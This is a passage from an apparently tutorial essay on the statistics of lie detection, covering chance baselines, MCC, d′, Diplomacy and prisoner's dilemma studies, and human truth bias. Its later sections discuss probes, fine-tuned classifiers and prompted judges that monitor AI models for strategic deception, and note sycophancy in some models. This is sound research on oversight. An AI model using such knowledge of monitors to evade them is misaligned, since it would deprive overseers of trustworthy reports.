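| Fair coin | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*) | 0 |
| "Yes" at the base rate | *p* | *p*² + (1 − *p*)² | 0.5 | *p* | 0 |

A guesser who always gives the same answer has an MCC of 0 only by convention, because one row of the table is empty and the formula divides zero by zero. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) treats MCC as undefined in that case, and F1 as undefined for a guesser who never says "yes". Most software prints 0 for both. The MCC of 0 credited to the Diplomacy players, all of whom had supposedly predicted loyalty every time, also follows this convention.

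With numbers in place of *p*, the accuracy and F1 columns look like this. Balanced accuracy and MCC stay at 0.5 and 0 throughout.

| Guesser | Accuracy, *p* = 50% | Accuracy, *p* = 14% | Accuracy, *p* = 5% | F1, *p* = 50% | F1, *p* = 14% | F1, *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 50% | 86% | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always yes | 50% | 14% | 5% | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
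| "Yes" at the base rate | 50% | 75.9% | 90.5% | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

A detector should have to beat the best guessing strategy for the measure being used. For accuracy, that strategy is to always give the more common answer, which is called the majority baseline. For F1, it is to always answer "yes", because a guesser's F1 is 2*pq* / (*p* + *q*), where *p* is the base rate and *q* is the proportion of "yes" guesses, and this rises with *q*. The choice of guessing strategy makes no difference for balanced accuracy, Peirce's score or MCC, which is a good reason to use one of them.

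Van de Bijl and colleagues define their baseline this way, as the best expected score of any such guesser. They find that for most measures the best guesser says "yes" either (almost) always or (almost) never. A follow-up paper, *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023), proves that no method of guessing without looking at the cases has a better expected score than this baseline, for any measure that ignores the order of the cases. The one caveat is that, for accuracy, the guesser must know which outcome is more common.

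The table shows how a paper can make its detector look better than it is without stating anything false. If 14% of messages are lies, a detector with an F1 of 0.24 does slightly worse than calling every message a lie, which scores 0.25. The same detector looks much better when compared with guessing "lie" at the base rate, which scores 0.14. On a balanced set, an F1 of 0.65 is also worse than calling every message a lie, though it would be an excellent result at a base rate of 5%.

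The base-rate guesser is the strongest chance baseline for macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for lies and truths. It scores 0.5 at any base rate, and no other guesser can do better. Guessing "lie" slightly more often would lower the F1 score for truths by as much as it raised the score for lies. Always answering "truth" scores less than 0.5, so a paper that reports macro F1 against the majority baseline is using a baseline that is a little low.

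Even when a measure has a fixed chance baseline, its scores may not be comparable between data sets with different base rates. The invented detector from the beginning, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, has a Peirce's score of 0.6 and a balanced accuracy of 0.8 at any base rate. But when the share of statements that are lies drops from 50% to 5%, its MCC falls from 0.6 to 0.31 and its F1 from 0.80 to 0.29. A reader who saw an MCC of 0.6 in one paper and 0.31 in another might conclude that the first detector was twice as good, even if both papers had tested the same one.

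### How many lies the Diplomacy players caught

The choice of baseline matters a great deal in *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), one of the best-known studies of lying in Diplomacy. The researchers recruited players for twelve online games and passed all their messages through a program. Senders had to mark each message as truthful or as a lie before it went out, and recipients then marked whether they believed it. This produced 17,289 messages labeled by both sides. Long messages that mixed truth and falsehood counted as lies.

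The paper states that "Humans spot 88.3% of lies", and adds that this sounds better than it is because lies are so rare. Taken literally, 88.3% would be a remarkable recall. But the same paper also counts how many of the lies in its two test games were caught, and by whom:

| | Model caught it | Model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Player caught it | 10 | 32 |
| Player missed it | 28 | 137 |

That makes 207 lies, of which the players caught 42, or 20%. The two figures can't both be recall. The paper doesn't print the full table of the players' hits and false alarms, but it prints enough numbers to reconstruct it.

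1. The test games contain 2,475 messages. With 207 lies, that leaves 2,268 truthful ones.
2. The players' F1 for lies is 0.225 (the paper prints 22.5). F1 is twice the hits divided by alarms plus lies, so 0.225 = 84 / (alarms + 207).
3. Solving this gives about 166 alarms. Since 42 were right, about 124 were false. Because of rounding in the F1, the true number could be 125.

| | Lie | Truth | Total |
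|---|---|---|---|
| Player suspected a lie | 42 | 124 | 166 |
| Player believed it | 165 | 2,144 | 2,309 |
| Total | 207 | 2,268 | 2,475 |

The players therefore judged 42 + 2,144 = 2,186 of the 2,475 messages correctly, or 88.3%. So the figure is almost certainly overall accuracy, mistakenly described as recall. The players' macro F1 in the reconstructed table, 0.581, also matches the 58.1 given in the paper.

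When 88.3% is read as accuracy, its baseline is the score for believing every message, which is 2,268 / 2,475 = 91.6%. The players judged 82 fewer messages correctly than this baseline for the same reason that Finley did worse than the ignoramus, since only a quarter of their suspicions were right.

Players in these games could tell lies from truths somewhat better than chance, although the accuracy figure doesn't show it. If they had assigned their 166 suspicions at random, they would have caught about 14 lies, a third of the number they did catch. Their F1 was 0.225, compared with 0.154 for a player who suspects every message. Their Peirce score was 0.203 − 0.055 = 0.148, and their MCC was 0.164.

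Peskov and colleagues also report that their best model, a neural network that uses the earlier messages and information about who is winning, predicts lies nearly as well as the players. Its macro F1 is 57.2, compared with 58.1 for the players. The claim is fair, but the players' score is a low standard, since the model nearly matched it while missing 169 of the 207 lies.

A chance baseline has to be calculated from the test cases. In the nine games that Peskov and colleagues used for training, 591 of 13,132 messages were lies, or 4.5%. In the two test games, the rate was 8.4%. Labeling every test message a lie gives an F1 of 0.154. Calculating that baseline from the training rate would give 0.086 and make the players' lead over chance look twice as large as it was.

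### Baselines that know a little

A detector that does better than guessing has picked up some information about the cases, but that information may have little to do with deceit. To find out, researchers can compare the detector with another simple baseline that uses one easily obtained piece of information, and see how much of the detector's advantage remains.

Elapsed time is often the easiest baseline to build. In Diplomacy, knowing an alliance's age wouldn't improve accuracy over always predicting "no betrayal", because even among young alliances, which break more often than old ones, "betrayal" would be wrong about two times in three. But knowing the age would raise Peirce's score above 0, so a detector trained on unmatched alliances should have to beat one trained on age alone.

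Topic can raise the baseline even more. Suppose people write about ten topics, and 80% of the texts are lies on five of them but only 20% on the other five. Half of all the texts are lies, so guessing scores 50%, but a rule that gives the more common answer for each topic scores 80%. A classifier that reads the texts will very likely learn to recognise the topics, and its 80% accuracy will look like an ability to detect lies.

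Surface cues are words and habits of style that can be counted without understanding the text. Peskov and colleagues tested one such baseline, fixed lists of words for things like claims, comparisons and references to the future, which Niculae's team had used to study betrayal. The lists alone reached a macro F1 of 52.8. Against the proper guessing score of 50, that is about a third of the players' lead. (The paper's own majority baseline scores 47.8 on this measure, which makes every detector look two points better than it should.)

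Surface cues are a particular worry when the lies and the truths come from different sources. For some collections of hotel reviews, researchers took the truthful reviews from websites and commissioned the false ones. A classifier could score well on these by distinguishing customers from hired writers.

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, suspected that much of the reported success in detecting lies from text had causes of this kind. They built three collections, two in German and one in English, in which texts are labeled according to what their writers believe. In the first, a participant might be asked to argue that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and afterwards he said whether he believed it. His text counted as honest if he believed the claim, even though it is false, and as deceptive if he didn't.

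In this design, believers and unbelievers argue for the same claim, so a classifier can't identify the lies just by checking the facts. The researchers started with 50 questions and kept the 30 on which people's beliefs varied most. If nobody believed a claim, nearly every argument for it would be a lie, and a classifier could guess the answer from the topic alone. The researchers also worried that arguing persuasively that, say, watermelon causes indigestion might lead people to partly believe it. For the second and third collections, they therefore asked about beliefs before and after the writing, and used true and false versions of each claim.

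Velutharambath and colleagues then tried three kinds of detector: classifiers using counted features of the text, pre-trained language models, and large language models given only instructions. Some did well on older collections of lies, but all of them stayed near chance on the new ones. The verbal cues that psychologists associate with lying, such as fewer first-person pronouns and less sensory detail, had negligible correlations with the labels. Some cues correlated weakly with lying in the older English collections, but they differed from one collection to the next.

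Results like these fit the suspicion that earlier detectors had learned how each collection was made, but they don't prove it, because the new collections may also have been unusually hard. People have little to lose when they lie about watermelon seeds, and those with more to lose might give more away. Velutharambath and colleagues recognise this and tried to raise the stakes in the later versions, but the subject matter limits how high the stakes can be. The study is a good reason to distrust a high score from a single collection, but a much weaker reason to think that lies can never be detected from text.

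Their third kind of detector, a general language model asked whether a text is deceptive and given no training examples, is also a useful baseline. It shows what a well-read stranger could manage. A purpose-built detector that can't beat it has gained nothing from its training. But with simple instructions, the models in this study called most texts truthful, as did larger models. When told to reason step by step first, they called too many texts deceptive. Where lies are rare, a model that calls nearly every text truthful will seem hard to beat on accuracy, so the comparison should use balanced accuracy.

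For lie detectors used on AI systems, the equivalent check is a classifier that is given the system prompt and the question but not the answer being judged.

### Whether the lead could be luck

Even when the baseline is well chosen, a detector's small lead over it may come from the particular cases in the test. Researchers usually report an uncertainty interval for the detector's score, but readers need one for the difference between that score and the baseline's.

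A forecaster's lead in accuracy over "always no" is the average score across all cases, counting each hit as +1, each false alarm as −1 and every other case as 0. Finley's lead was −44 / 2,803, or −1.6 percentage points. Its standard error is the square root of (share of alarms − lead²) / number of cases, or 0.36 points. The 95% interval runs from about −2.3 to −0.9 points, so the higher accuracy of "always no" looks reliable.

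Whether Finley did better than chance is a separate question, and he did. Van de Bijl and colleagues give the distribution of hits for a guesser who flags a fixed number of cases at random. For 100 alarms among Finley's forecasts, the mean is 1.8 hits and the standard deviation is 1.3. Finley had 28. A paper could therefore truthfully report that his forecasts were "significantly better than chance" and 96.6% accurate, and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that his accuracy was better than chance. When a paper claims significance, it is worth checking which guesser the forecasts were tested against.

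Both calculations treat the 2,803 forecasts as independent, which they weren't. Finley issued forecasts for 18 districts at a time, and one storm system can produce tornadoes in several neighbouring districts on the same afternoon. One good reading of that day's weather map could therefore give him several hits, so the real interval is wider than the one above.

Messages and alliances have the same problem, and it can reverse a conclusion. For example, a test might have 20 games of 100 messages each, with lies making up half the messages in every game, so that guessing scores 50%. A detector gets 70% right in ten of the games and 40% right in the other ten, perhaps because it has learned a style of lying that only some groups of players use. Its overall accuracy is 55%. If all 2,000 messages were independent, the 95% interval would be about 53% to 57%, which is above chance. But the detector's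 accuracy depends on the game, and there are only 20 games. Accounting for the variation between games widens the interval to about 48% to 62%, so the detector may be no better than guessing in new games.

The usual way to allow for the dependence between messages in the same game is a bootstrap that redraws whole games instead of single messages. A program draws 20 games at random from the 20, allowing repeats, and keeps every message in each game it draws. It calculates the difference between the detector's score and the best guesser's score, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval. The program must recalculate the guesser's score for each draw, because some games contain more lying than others. If the cases are grouped by speaker instead of by game, it should draw speakers. If the same people play in several games, as some of Peskov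 and colleagues' players did, even whole games are not fully independent.

Resampling can't make up for a shortage of games. If the players in *It Takes Two to Lie* had judged 2,475 independent messages, their Peirce's score of 0.148 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.20. But the messages came from only two games. Resampling two games with replacement gives the first game twice, the second game twice or one of each, and three possible samples are too few for an interval. A researcher could instead resample pairs of players, which would account for the similarity of messages within a conversation, but the resulting interval would still be a poor guide to how players might score in a third game.

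## Separating skill from a readiness to believe or accuse

The Diplomacy players missed four lies in five. They may have been unable to tell lies from truths, or they may have doubted many messages and decided to believe them anyway. Accuracy can't separate these explanations, because it depends both on how well a judge can tell lies from truths and on which answer she favours when unsure.

Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. It assumes that every statement leaves the judge with an impression of dishonesty, which may be weak or strong. The impressions left by truths form a bell curve, and those left by lies form another of the same width, somewhat higher on the scale. The judge calls a statement a lie if the impression exceeds her threshold. Two numbers then describe her:

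- Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A judge who cannot tell lies from truths has a d′ of 0.
- The criterion, written *c*, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to her threshold. It is 0 if she leans neither way, positive if she leans towards believing and negative if she leans towards accusing.

Both can be calculated from recall and the false positive rate. If z(*x*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *x* of the curve below it, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1, then:

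- d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)
- *c* = −[z(recall) + z(false positive rate)] / 2

Here are four invented judges who each hear 100 lies and 100 truths.

| Judge | Lies called lies | Truths called lies | Accuracy | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69 | 31 | 69% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Trusting | 31 | 7 | 62% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Suspicious | 93 | 69 | 62% | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Neutral, less skilled | 62 | 38 | 62% | 0.6 | 0 |

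The first three judges are equally good at telling lies from truths, but the trusting and suspicious ones are each seven percentage points less accurate because they lean toward believing or accusing. The fourth judge is as accurate as those two but has much less skill. Peirce's score doesn't distinguish these last three judges either. It is 0.24 for each of them and 0.38 for the first judge, because it depends on the judge's threshold as well as skill.

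The measure d′ is independent of the threshold only if the two curves have the same width. It is also infinite for a judge who catches every lie or never mistakes a truth for a lie. This happens easily in short tests, so researchers have to adjust such scores before using them.

The Diplomacy players had a d′ of about 0.77 and a *c* of about 1.2, so most of their misses came from reluctance to accuse. With the same skill and a neutral threshold, they would have caught about 65% of the lies but would also have doubted 35% of the truths.

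### The average judge

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 published and unpublished reports, in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 messages. In a typical experiment, about 41 judges each heard 16 strangers speak for just under a minute. None of the judges had training or equipment, and in most of the experiments half the messages were lies.

On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. Earlier reviews of 10 and 39 studies had put the figure at about 57%. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but fewer than one group in seven averaged above 60%.

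Bond and DePaulo could calculate accuracy separately for truths and lies in just over half the groups. Those judges correctly classified 61.34% of truths and 47.55% of lies. (The paper's abstract gives 47% for lies, though 47.55% rounds to 48%.) So the judges called most messages truthful, including most of the lies. This tendency to judge messages truthful, whether or not they are, is called truth bias.

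These two averages give a d′ of about 0.23 and a *c* of about 0.17. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for each group and got a mean of 0.24. A judge with that d′ who heard one lie and one truth would find the lie less honest about 57% of the time. Removing her truth bias would barely help, because the highest accuracy she could reach on a balanced test, with a neutral threshold, is 54.8%.

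The paper also gives an effect size *d* of about 0.40, which is easily confused with d′ and sounds much more impressive. It is larger than about 60% of the average effects in a large survey of social psychology. But *d* divides the judges' advantage over chance by how much scores vary between judges. If nearly every judge scores a little above 50%, *d* can be fairly large even though each judge is wrong almost half the time.

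Judges' readiness to believe varied more between studies than their skill at telling lies from truths did. After allowing for sampling error, the standard deviation was 8.1 percentage points for the share of messages called truthful and 4.5 for accuracy. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and on truths was −0.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differed mainly in how readily judges called a message a lie.

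For example, judges called 57% of messages truthful in studies where speakers had no particular reason to want to be believed, and 53% in studies where they had one. Accuracy was 53.4% in the first group of studies and 53.9% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Motivated speakers seem to have looked more like liars whether or not they were lying. In experiments that varied motivation directly, however, their lies were slightly easier to tell from their truths, so motivation may affect both how honest speakers look and how accurately judges can detect their lies.

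Later reviews have kept the 54% figure but differed on what it means. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) examines why people do so poorly, including whether they hold a false stereotype of how liars behave. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data, focusing on truth bias and on the experimenters' practice of making half the messages lies.

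### Changing the share of lies

That habit matters because a truth-biased judge is more accurate when more of the messages are true. Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine published a formula for this in 2001. As Levine states it, accuracy is

(share of lies × accuracy on lies) + (share of truths × accuracy on truths).

With Bond and DePaulo's averages, the results are:

| Share of lies | Average judge's accuracy | Majority baseline | Lead |
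|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.4% | 50% | +4.4 points |
| 20% | 58.6% | 80% | −21.4 points |
| 5% | 60.7% | 95% | −34.3 points |

The judge's accuracy rises by six points as lies become rarer, though her skill hasn't changed, while the majority baseline rises by 45 points. The average judge beats that baseline only if between about 45% and 54% of the messages are lies. Most experimenters have chosen a share within that range, so a reader who knows only the 54% accuracy figure could easily think that human judgment would also beat the baseline outside it.

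The formula is arithmetically true of any judge. The empirical claim is that accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths both stay roughly the same when the share of lies changes, so overall accuracy changes linearly with that share. If judges noticed that most messages were lies and became more suspicious, the relationship would no longer be linear.

*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues) tested this in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. In all three, accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages, with an average correlation of 0.61. This held whether the judges questioned the speakers or only watched, and whether or not they already knew them. The judges evidently did not adjust much to the share of lies, so an experimenter could raise or lower accuracy considerably by changing the share of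 honest messages.

### Whether to believe by default

Levine (2014) argues in his truth-default theory that people ordinarily presume others are honest and do not consider deception unless something prompts them to. He thinks this is sensible because most of what people hear is true, and believing it lets them communicate and cooperate efficiently, though they are occasionally fooled.

In signal detection theory, a judge who wants to maximise accuracy should call a statement a lie only if her impression of it is strong enough to outweigh the rarity of lies. If 5% of statements are lies, there are 19 truths for every lie, and the best threshold is ln(19) / d′ above the midpoint between the average impressions made by truths and by lies. For a judge with a d′ of 0.23, that is about 13 standard deviations, so she should practically never accuse anyone. A judge with a d′ of 1 should still accuse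 so rarely that she would catch fewer than 1% of lies.

This argument assumes that the goal is accuracy. If missing a lie does 19 times as much harm as a false accusation, the same judge should use a neutral threshold even when only 5% of statements are lies. A fraud investigator might reasonably weigh the two errors this way. He also hears different statements than most people do, and far more than 5% of them may be lies.

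A second, psychological objection comes from interpersonal deception theory, which David Buller and Judee Burgoon proposed in 1996. It holds that people do sense deceit and that live conversation makes a difference. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to Burgoon, sets out the disagreement with Park and Levine, who hold that truth bias makes people insensitive to deception with or without interaction. The evidence on interaction favours Park and Levine. Besides the three experiments above, Bond and DePaulo found 11 studies comparing judges who spoke to the sender with judges who only observed, and any advantage from speaking to the sender was no larger than chance variation would explain. But "insensitive" is too strong, since a d′ of 0.24 is small but not zero.

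Bond and DePaulo also explain truth bias differently. They think people judge other people's lies more harshly than their own, and hesitate to call a statement a lie because this implies that the speaker is a liar. If so, some of the apparent belief in these experiments may be politeness. The bias disappeared when motivated speakers appeared on video without sound, and judges called only 47% of their messages truthful. The accuracy figures in the table above describe an average experiment, so putting them into Park and Levine's formula for a police interview would be a guess.

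### Lie-detection wizards

An average of 54% could hide a few people who are very good. The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman claimed to have found some, whom they called wizards. Payne's 2004 newspaper report, *TEST OF TRUTH If sleeping dogs lie, wizards will spot it*, gives the number as 31 out of more than 13,000 people tested. The volunteers, who included lawyers, police officers and therapists, each watched up to three sets of videos. In some of the videos, people said whether they had stolen $50.

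Charles Bond, who worked on the 2006 meta-analysis, and his co-author Uysal objected that luck could explain the scores. Whether luck could explain them depends heavily on the rule for classifying someone as a wizard. Suppose 13,000 people each take three tests of ten statements, everyone has a 54% chance of judging any statement correctly, and a wizard must get at least nine right on the first test.

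- If a wizard must also get at least eight right on both of the other tests, luck will produce about two wizards.
- If eight right on either of the other tests is enough, luck will produce about 44.

Finding 31 wizards would be strong evidence of talent under the stricter rule but no evidence under the looser one. The number of people who took all three tests matters just as much, because those who stopped after one could not qualify.

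O'Sullivan replied in an article whose title raises the question of whether expert lie detectors are mythical, like unicorns, or merely rare, like Tiger Woods. According to The Daily Omnivore's *Truth Wizard* (2013), her critics were attacking a chapter about the early stages of a research programme still under way. She also thought that averaging over everybody hides specialised skill. In Science News' *Lie defectives*, she says that individuals differ significantly "if you pick your subjects appropriately", and the article describes some therapists as quick to spot lies about feelings and some police officers as good at spotting lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo disagreed on the basis of 142 studies with 19,801 judges, which they had used to estimate how widely people's scores would vary on an infinitely long test, where luck averages out.

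O'Sullivan's point about specialised skill is reasonable, but it also makes lucky results easier to find, since a researcher who can choose the group and the type of lie after the test has many more chances of a high score. Retesting is a better way to settle the matter. If the 31 wizards were just lucky ordinary judges, only about three would get eight or more right on a new test of ten.

Gary Bond (2008), who is not the Bond of the meta-analysis, did retest his top scorers in *Deception Detection Expertise*. He showed students and law enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons and identified two experts, both correctional officers at the US Bureau of Indian Affairs. They were right more than 80% of the time in the first assessment and 90% in the second. Luck is a poor explanation for two scores that high. The results suggest that a few people may really be this good, at least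 with speakers like these, but two people are not enough to show how rare such skill is.

### Predicting who will defect

Defection might be easier to predict than lying, because a judge can consider the other person's character as well as whether one statement is true. The best-known test is an experiment by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, published in 1993. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) describes its design. Ninety-nine strangers talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. Mutual cooperation paid each player $2, and mutual defection paid each $1. A player who defected against a cooperator got $3, and the cooperator got nothing. Players could promise to cooperate, but their promises were not binding. Each player then predicted what the other two would do, which made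 198 predictions in total.

Frank and his colleagues reported that players cooperated 73.7% of the time, and that 80.7% of the predictions of cooperation and 56.8% of the predictions of defection were right. Those percentages are enough to reconstruct the table:

| | Defected | Cooperated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted defection | 21 | 16 | 37 |
| Predicted cooperation | 31 | 130 | 161 |
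| Total | 52 | 146 | 198 |

The players made 151 correct predictions, or 76%. If they had assigned their 37 predictions of defection at random, they would have got about 128 right, or 65%, which is the chance baseline for their rate of predicting defection. Always predicting cooperation would have got 146 right, only five fewer than the players.

The narrow lead over "always cooperate" understates their skill because defections were fairly rare. Their d′ was about 1.0, four times that of the average lie detector. They also leaned towards trust, with a *c* of about 0.7, and predicted only 21 of the 52 defections.

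Later studies found a smaller effect. Sparks and colleagues ran three new experiments and combined them with Frank's and two others in which the players knew a game was coming. They used the odds ratio, which here is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who will cooperate, divided by the odds that she predicts it from someone who will defect. Random guessing gives 1. Frank's table gives 5.5, and the six studies together give 2.19, with a 95% interval from 1.34 to 3.57. A player with that combined odds ratio who expected cooperation from 65% of defectors would expect it from about 80% of cooperators. For lie detection, Bond and DePaulo's data give an odds ratio of 1.46.

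The results of the six studies varied more than chance would explain. One of the three new experiments found no effect, with an odds ratio of 0.90. Players in that experiment who already knew each other were right in 70% of their predictions, while random guesses at the same rates would have scored 74.5%. However, Sparks and colleagues left out everyone who had announced that they would defect. Partners always believed these players, so including them would have raised the scores.

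Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, changed the design by not announcing the game. They had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes, then surprised them with a prisoner's dilemma. The players cooperated in 136 of 206 decisions. When asked what their partners had done to them, they were right 109 times, compared with 108.1 expected from random guesses with the same proportion of each answer. Always answering "cooperated" would have been right 136 times.

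Most of these players seem to have assumed that others would act as they did. In 87% of cases, a player's guess about her partner matched the choice she had already made towards that partner. People who watched the conversations on video could not do this, yet they did little better. Viewers who learned about the game only after watching got 228 of 409 guesses right, against 210 expected, and those who knew beforehand got 213 of 411, against 207 expected.

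The two designs test different abilities. When players know about the game in advance, they can ask each other for promises, so predicting defection partly means spotting false promises. Manson and colleagues regard this as a form of lie detection. Sparks and colleagues reply that defectors have a reason to seem trustworthy only if they know about the game, so an unannounced game leaves out the deception that judges need to detect. Together, the results suggest that people learn something about a particular decision by discussing it, but little from ten minutes of small talk.

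Some television game shows have larger stakes. In the split-or-steal format, two contestants talk and then secretly choose whether to share a prize or try to take it all. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, asked people to watch such a show and estimate the chance that each contestant would share. Their estimates averaged only seven percentage points higher for contestants who shared than for those who did not. The observers correctly expected more sharing from contestants who volunteered a promise.

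People can do worse than guessing when they choose a partner. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* predicted that players would do no better than the base rate when deciding whom to play with. Instead, players were more likely to reject people who intended to cooperate than people who intended to defect. In signal detection terms, d′ was negative, which could happen if the defectors were better at making themselves attractive as partners.

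### Language models as judges of human lies

Researchers have recently given the same tests to large language models, whose readiness to believe or accuse varies far more than people's. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and models. The people called 59% to 64% of statements true and were right 50% to 53% of the time. The models called 67% to 99% true, depending on the model and the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4 did not raise the possibility of deception unless asked about it.

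*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that models that reason before answering are less credulous than other models but more credulous than people. Several advanced models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, did well on truths and badly on lies. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with people, but truth bias alone would produce the same pattern. A model that calls most statements true will score well on truths even if it can't tell them from lies.

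Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, found the opposite bias. In 12 studies, they had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judge people's statements while playing various characters, and they varied the setting, the length of the statements and the share of lies. The model's best accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about people's feelings towards their friends. Overall, it was more likely than people to call statements lies and much less accurate, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*.

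Michigan State University's (2025) account of the study gives the model's accuracy as 85.8% on lies and 19.5% on truths. Someone who saw only the first figure might think the model detected lies well. Together, the two figures give a d′ of about 0.21, close to the 0.23 of Bond and DePaulo's average human judge, and a *c* of about −1.0. The model was about as good as people at telling lies from truths, and differed from them mainly in calling most statements lies. If 5% of statements were lies, Park and Levine's formula would give it an accuracy of 23%.

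These models are all old, and newer ones may not lean in the same direction. The lean may also change with the prompt. Velutharambath and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step could switch them from believing most texts to doubting most of them. Studies that test a model's ability to judge lies should therefore report its accuracy on lies and on truths separately, for each prompt.

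## Measuring detectors that give a score

A person judging statements usually answers "lie" or "truth", so researchers have to infer her threshold from her answers. Most lie detectors for AI systems give a score instead, so researchers can test one detector at every possible threshold and report the result in more ways.

Many of these detectors are probes, which read a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text). One of the best known comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They gave a model the same factual statements under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one, and trained a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's input excluded the last five tokens (pieces of words) of each statement, according to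 *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026). The classifier therefore had to learn how the instruction changed the activations, and couldn't just rely on whether the statement was true.

Researchers can also fine-tune a language model (train it further) to classify transcripts. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter. The probability of the letter for "yes" can serve as the score.

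Other detectors are ordinary language models prompted to judge a transcript. Cooney and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro rate, from 0 to 10, its confidence that a model was lying, and counted 8 or more as an alarm. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate prompt-based method. One agent splits the information a model received into single facts and weights each from 1 to 3. Another rates how far the model's response omitted, distorted, dodged or obscured each fact. The weighted average of these ratings is a score between 0 and 1.

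### Drawing the curve

Suppose a detector scores nine answers. The four lies get 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the five honest answers get 0.70, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. Lowering the threshold past one answer at a time gives nine settings:

| Alarm at or above | Hits | False alarms | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
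| 0.70 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 20% | 67% |
| 0.60 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 20% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 75% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.40 | 3 | 3 | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.30 | 4 | 3 | 100% | 60% | 57% |
| 0.20 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 4 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 44% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. It starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. With four lies and five honest answers, the curve goes up by a quarter each time the threshold passes a lie and right by a fifth each time it passes an honest answer. Guessing gives the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

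AUROC is the area under this curve. Each honest answer adds a strip one fifth wide and as tall as the recall at that point, so the area is 0.2 × (0.50 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1 + 1) = 0.80.

Comparing every lie with every honest answer gives the same number. With four lies and five honest answers, there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The lies at 0.95 and 0.80 outscore all five honest answers, the one at 0.60 outscores four and the one at 0.30 outscores two, so the lie scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, or 0.80. AUROC is therefore the probability that the detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score honest answers higher than lies.

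AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. If we replace each honest answer with ten copies of it, the share of lies falls from 44% to 7%, but each threshold still flags the same share of lies and the same share of honest answers, so the ROC curve doesn't move. AUROC is now 160 pairs out of 200, which is still 0.80. AUROC is therefore useful for comparing detectors tested at different base rates, as one research group's test set may be half lies and another's a tenth. The comparison assumes that both groups' cases are equally hard. Replacing easy honest answers with ones that resemble lies would lower AUROC at any base rate.

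Precision does change. At the 0.60 threshold, three of the four alarms were lies, but with the copies only three of 13 are, or 23%. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at each threshold, so it also changes with the base rate. Its chance level is the base rate, because that is the precision expected from random guessing. Researchers often reduce the curve to its average precision, which is the mean of the precision values taken each time the threshold, as it is lowered, reaches a lie's score. Average precision is 0.83 for the original nine answers, where chance is 0.44, and 0.59 with the copies, where chance is 0.07. The detector is the same in both cases, but a reader who saw only 0.83 and 0.59 might think the second number came from a worse one.

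A precision-recall curve from a balanced test can look very good but be a poor guide to how the detector will perform where lies are rare. A curve drawn at a realistic base rate shows directly how much checking is needed to catch each additional lie.

### Recall at a strict limit

Someone monitoring many answers, most of them honest, can tolerate only a low false positive rate, so the usual measure is recall at a fixed false positive rate. The researcher finds the threshold at which the detector flags, say, 1% of honest cases, and reports the share of lies it flags at that threshold. In the nine-answer example, recall at a 20% false positive rate is 75%.

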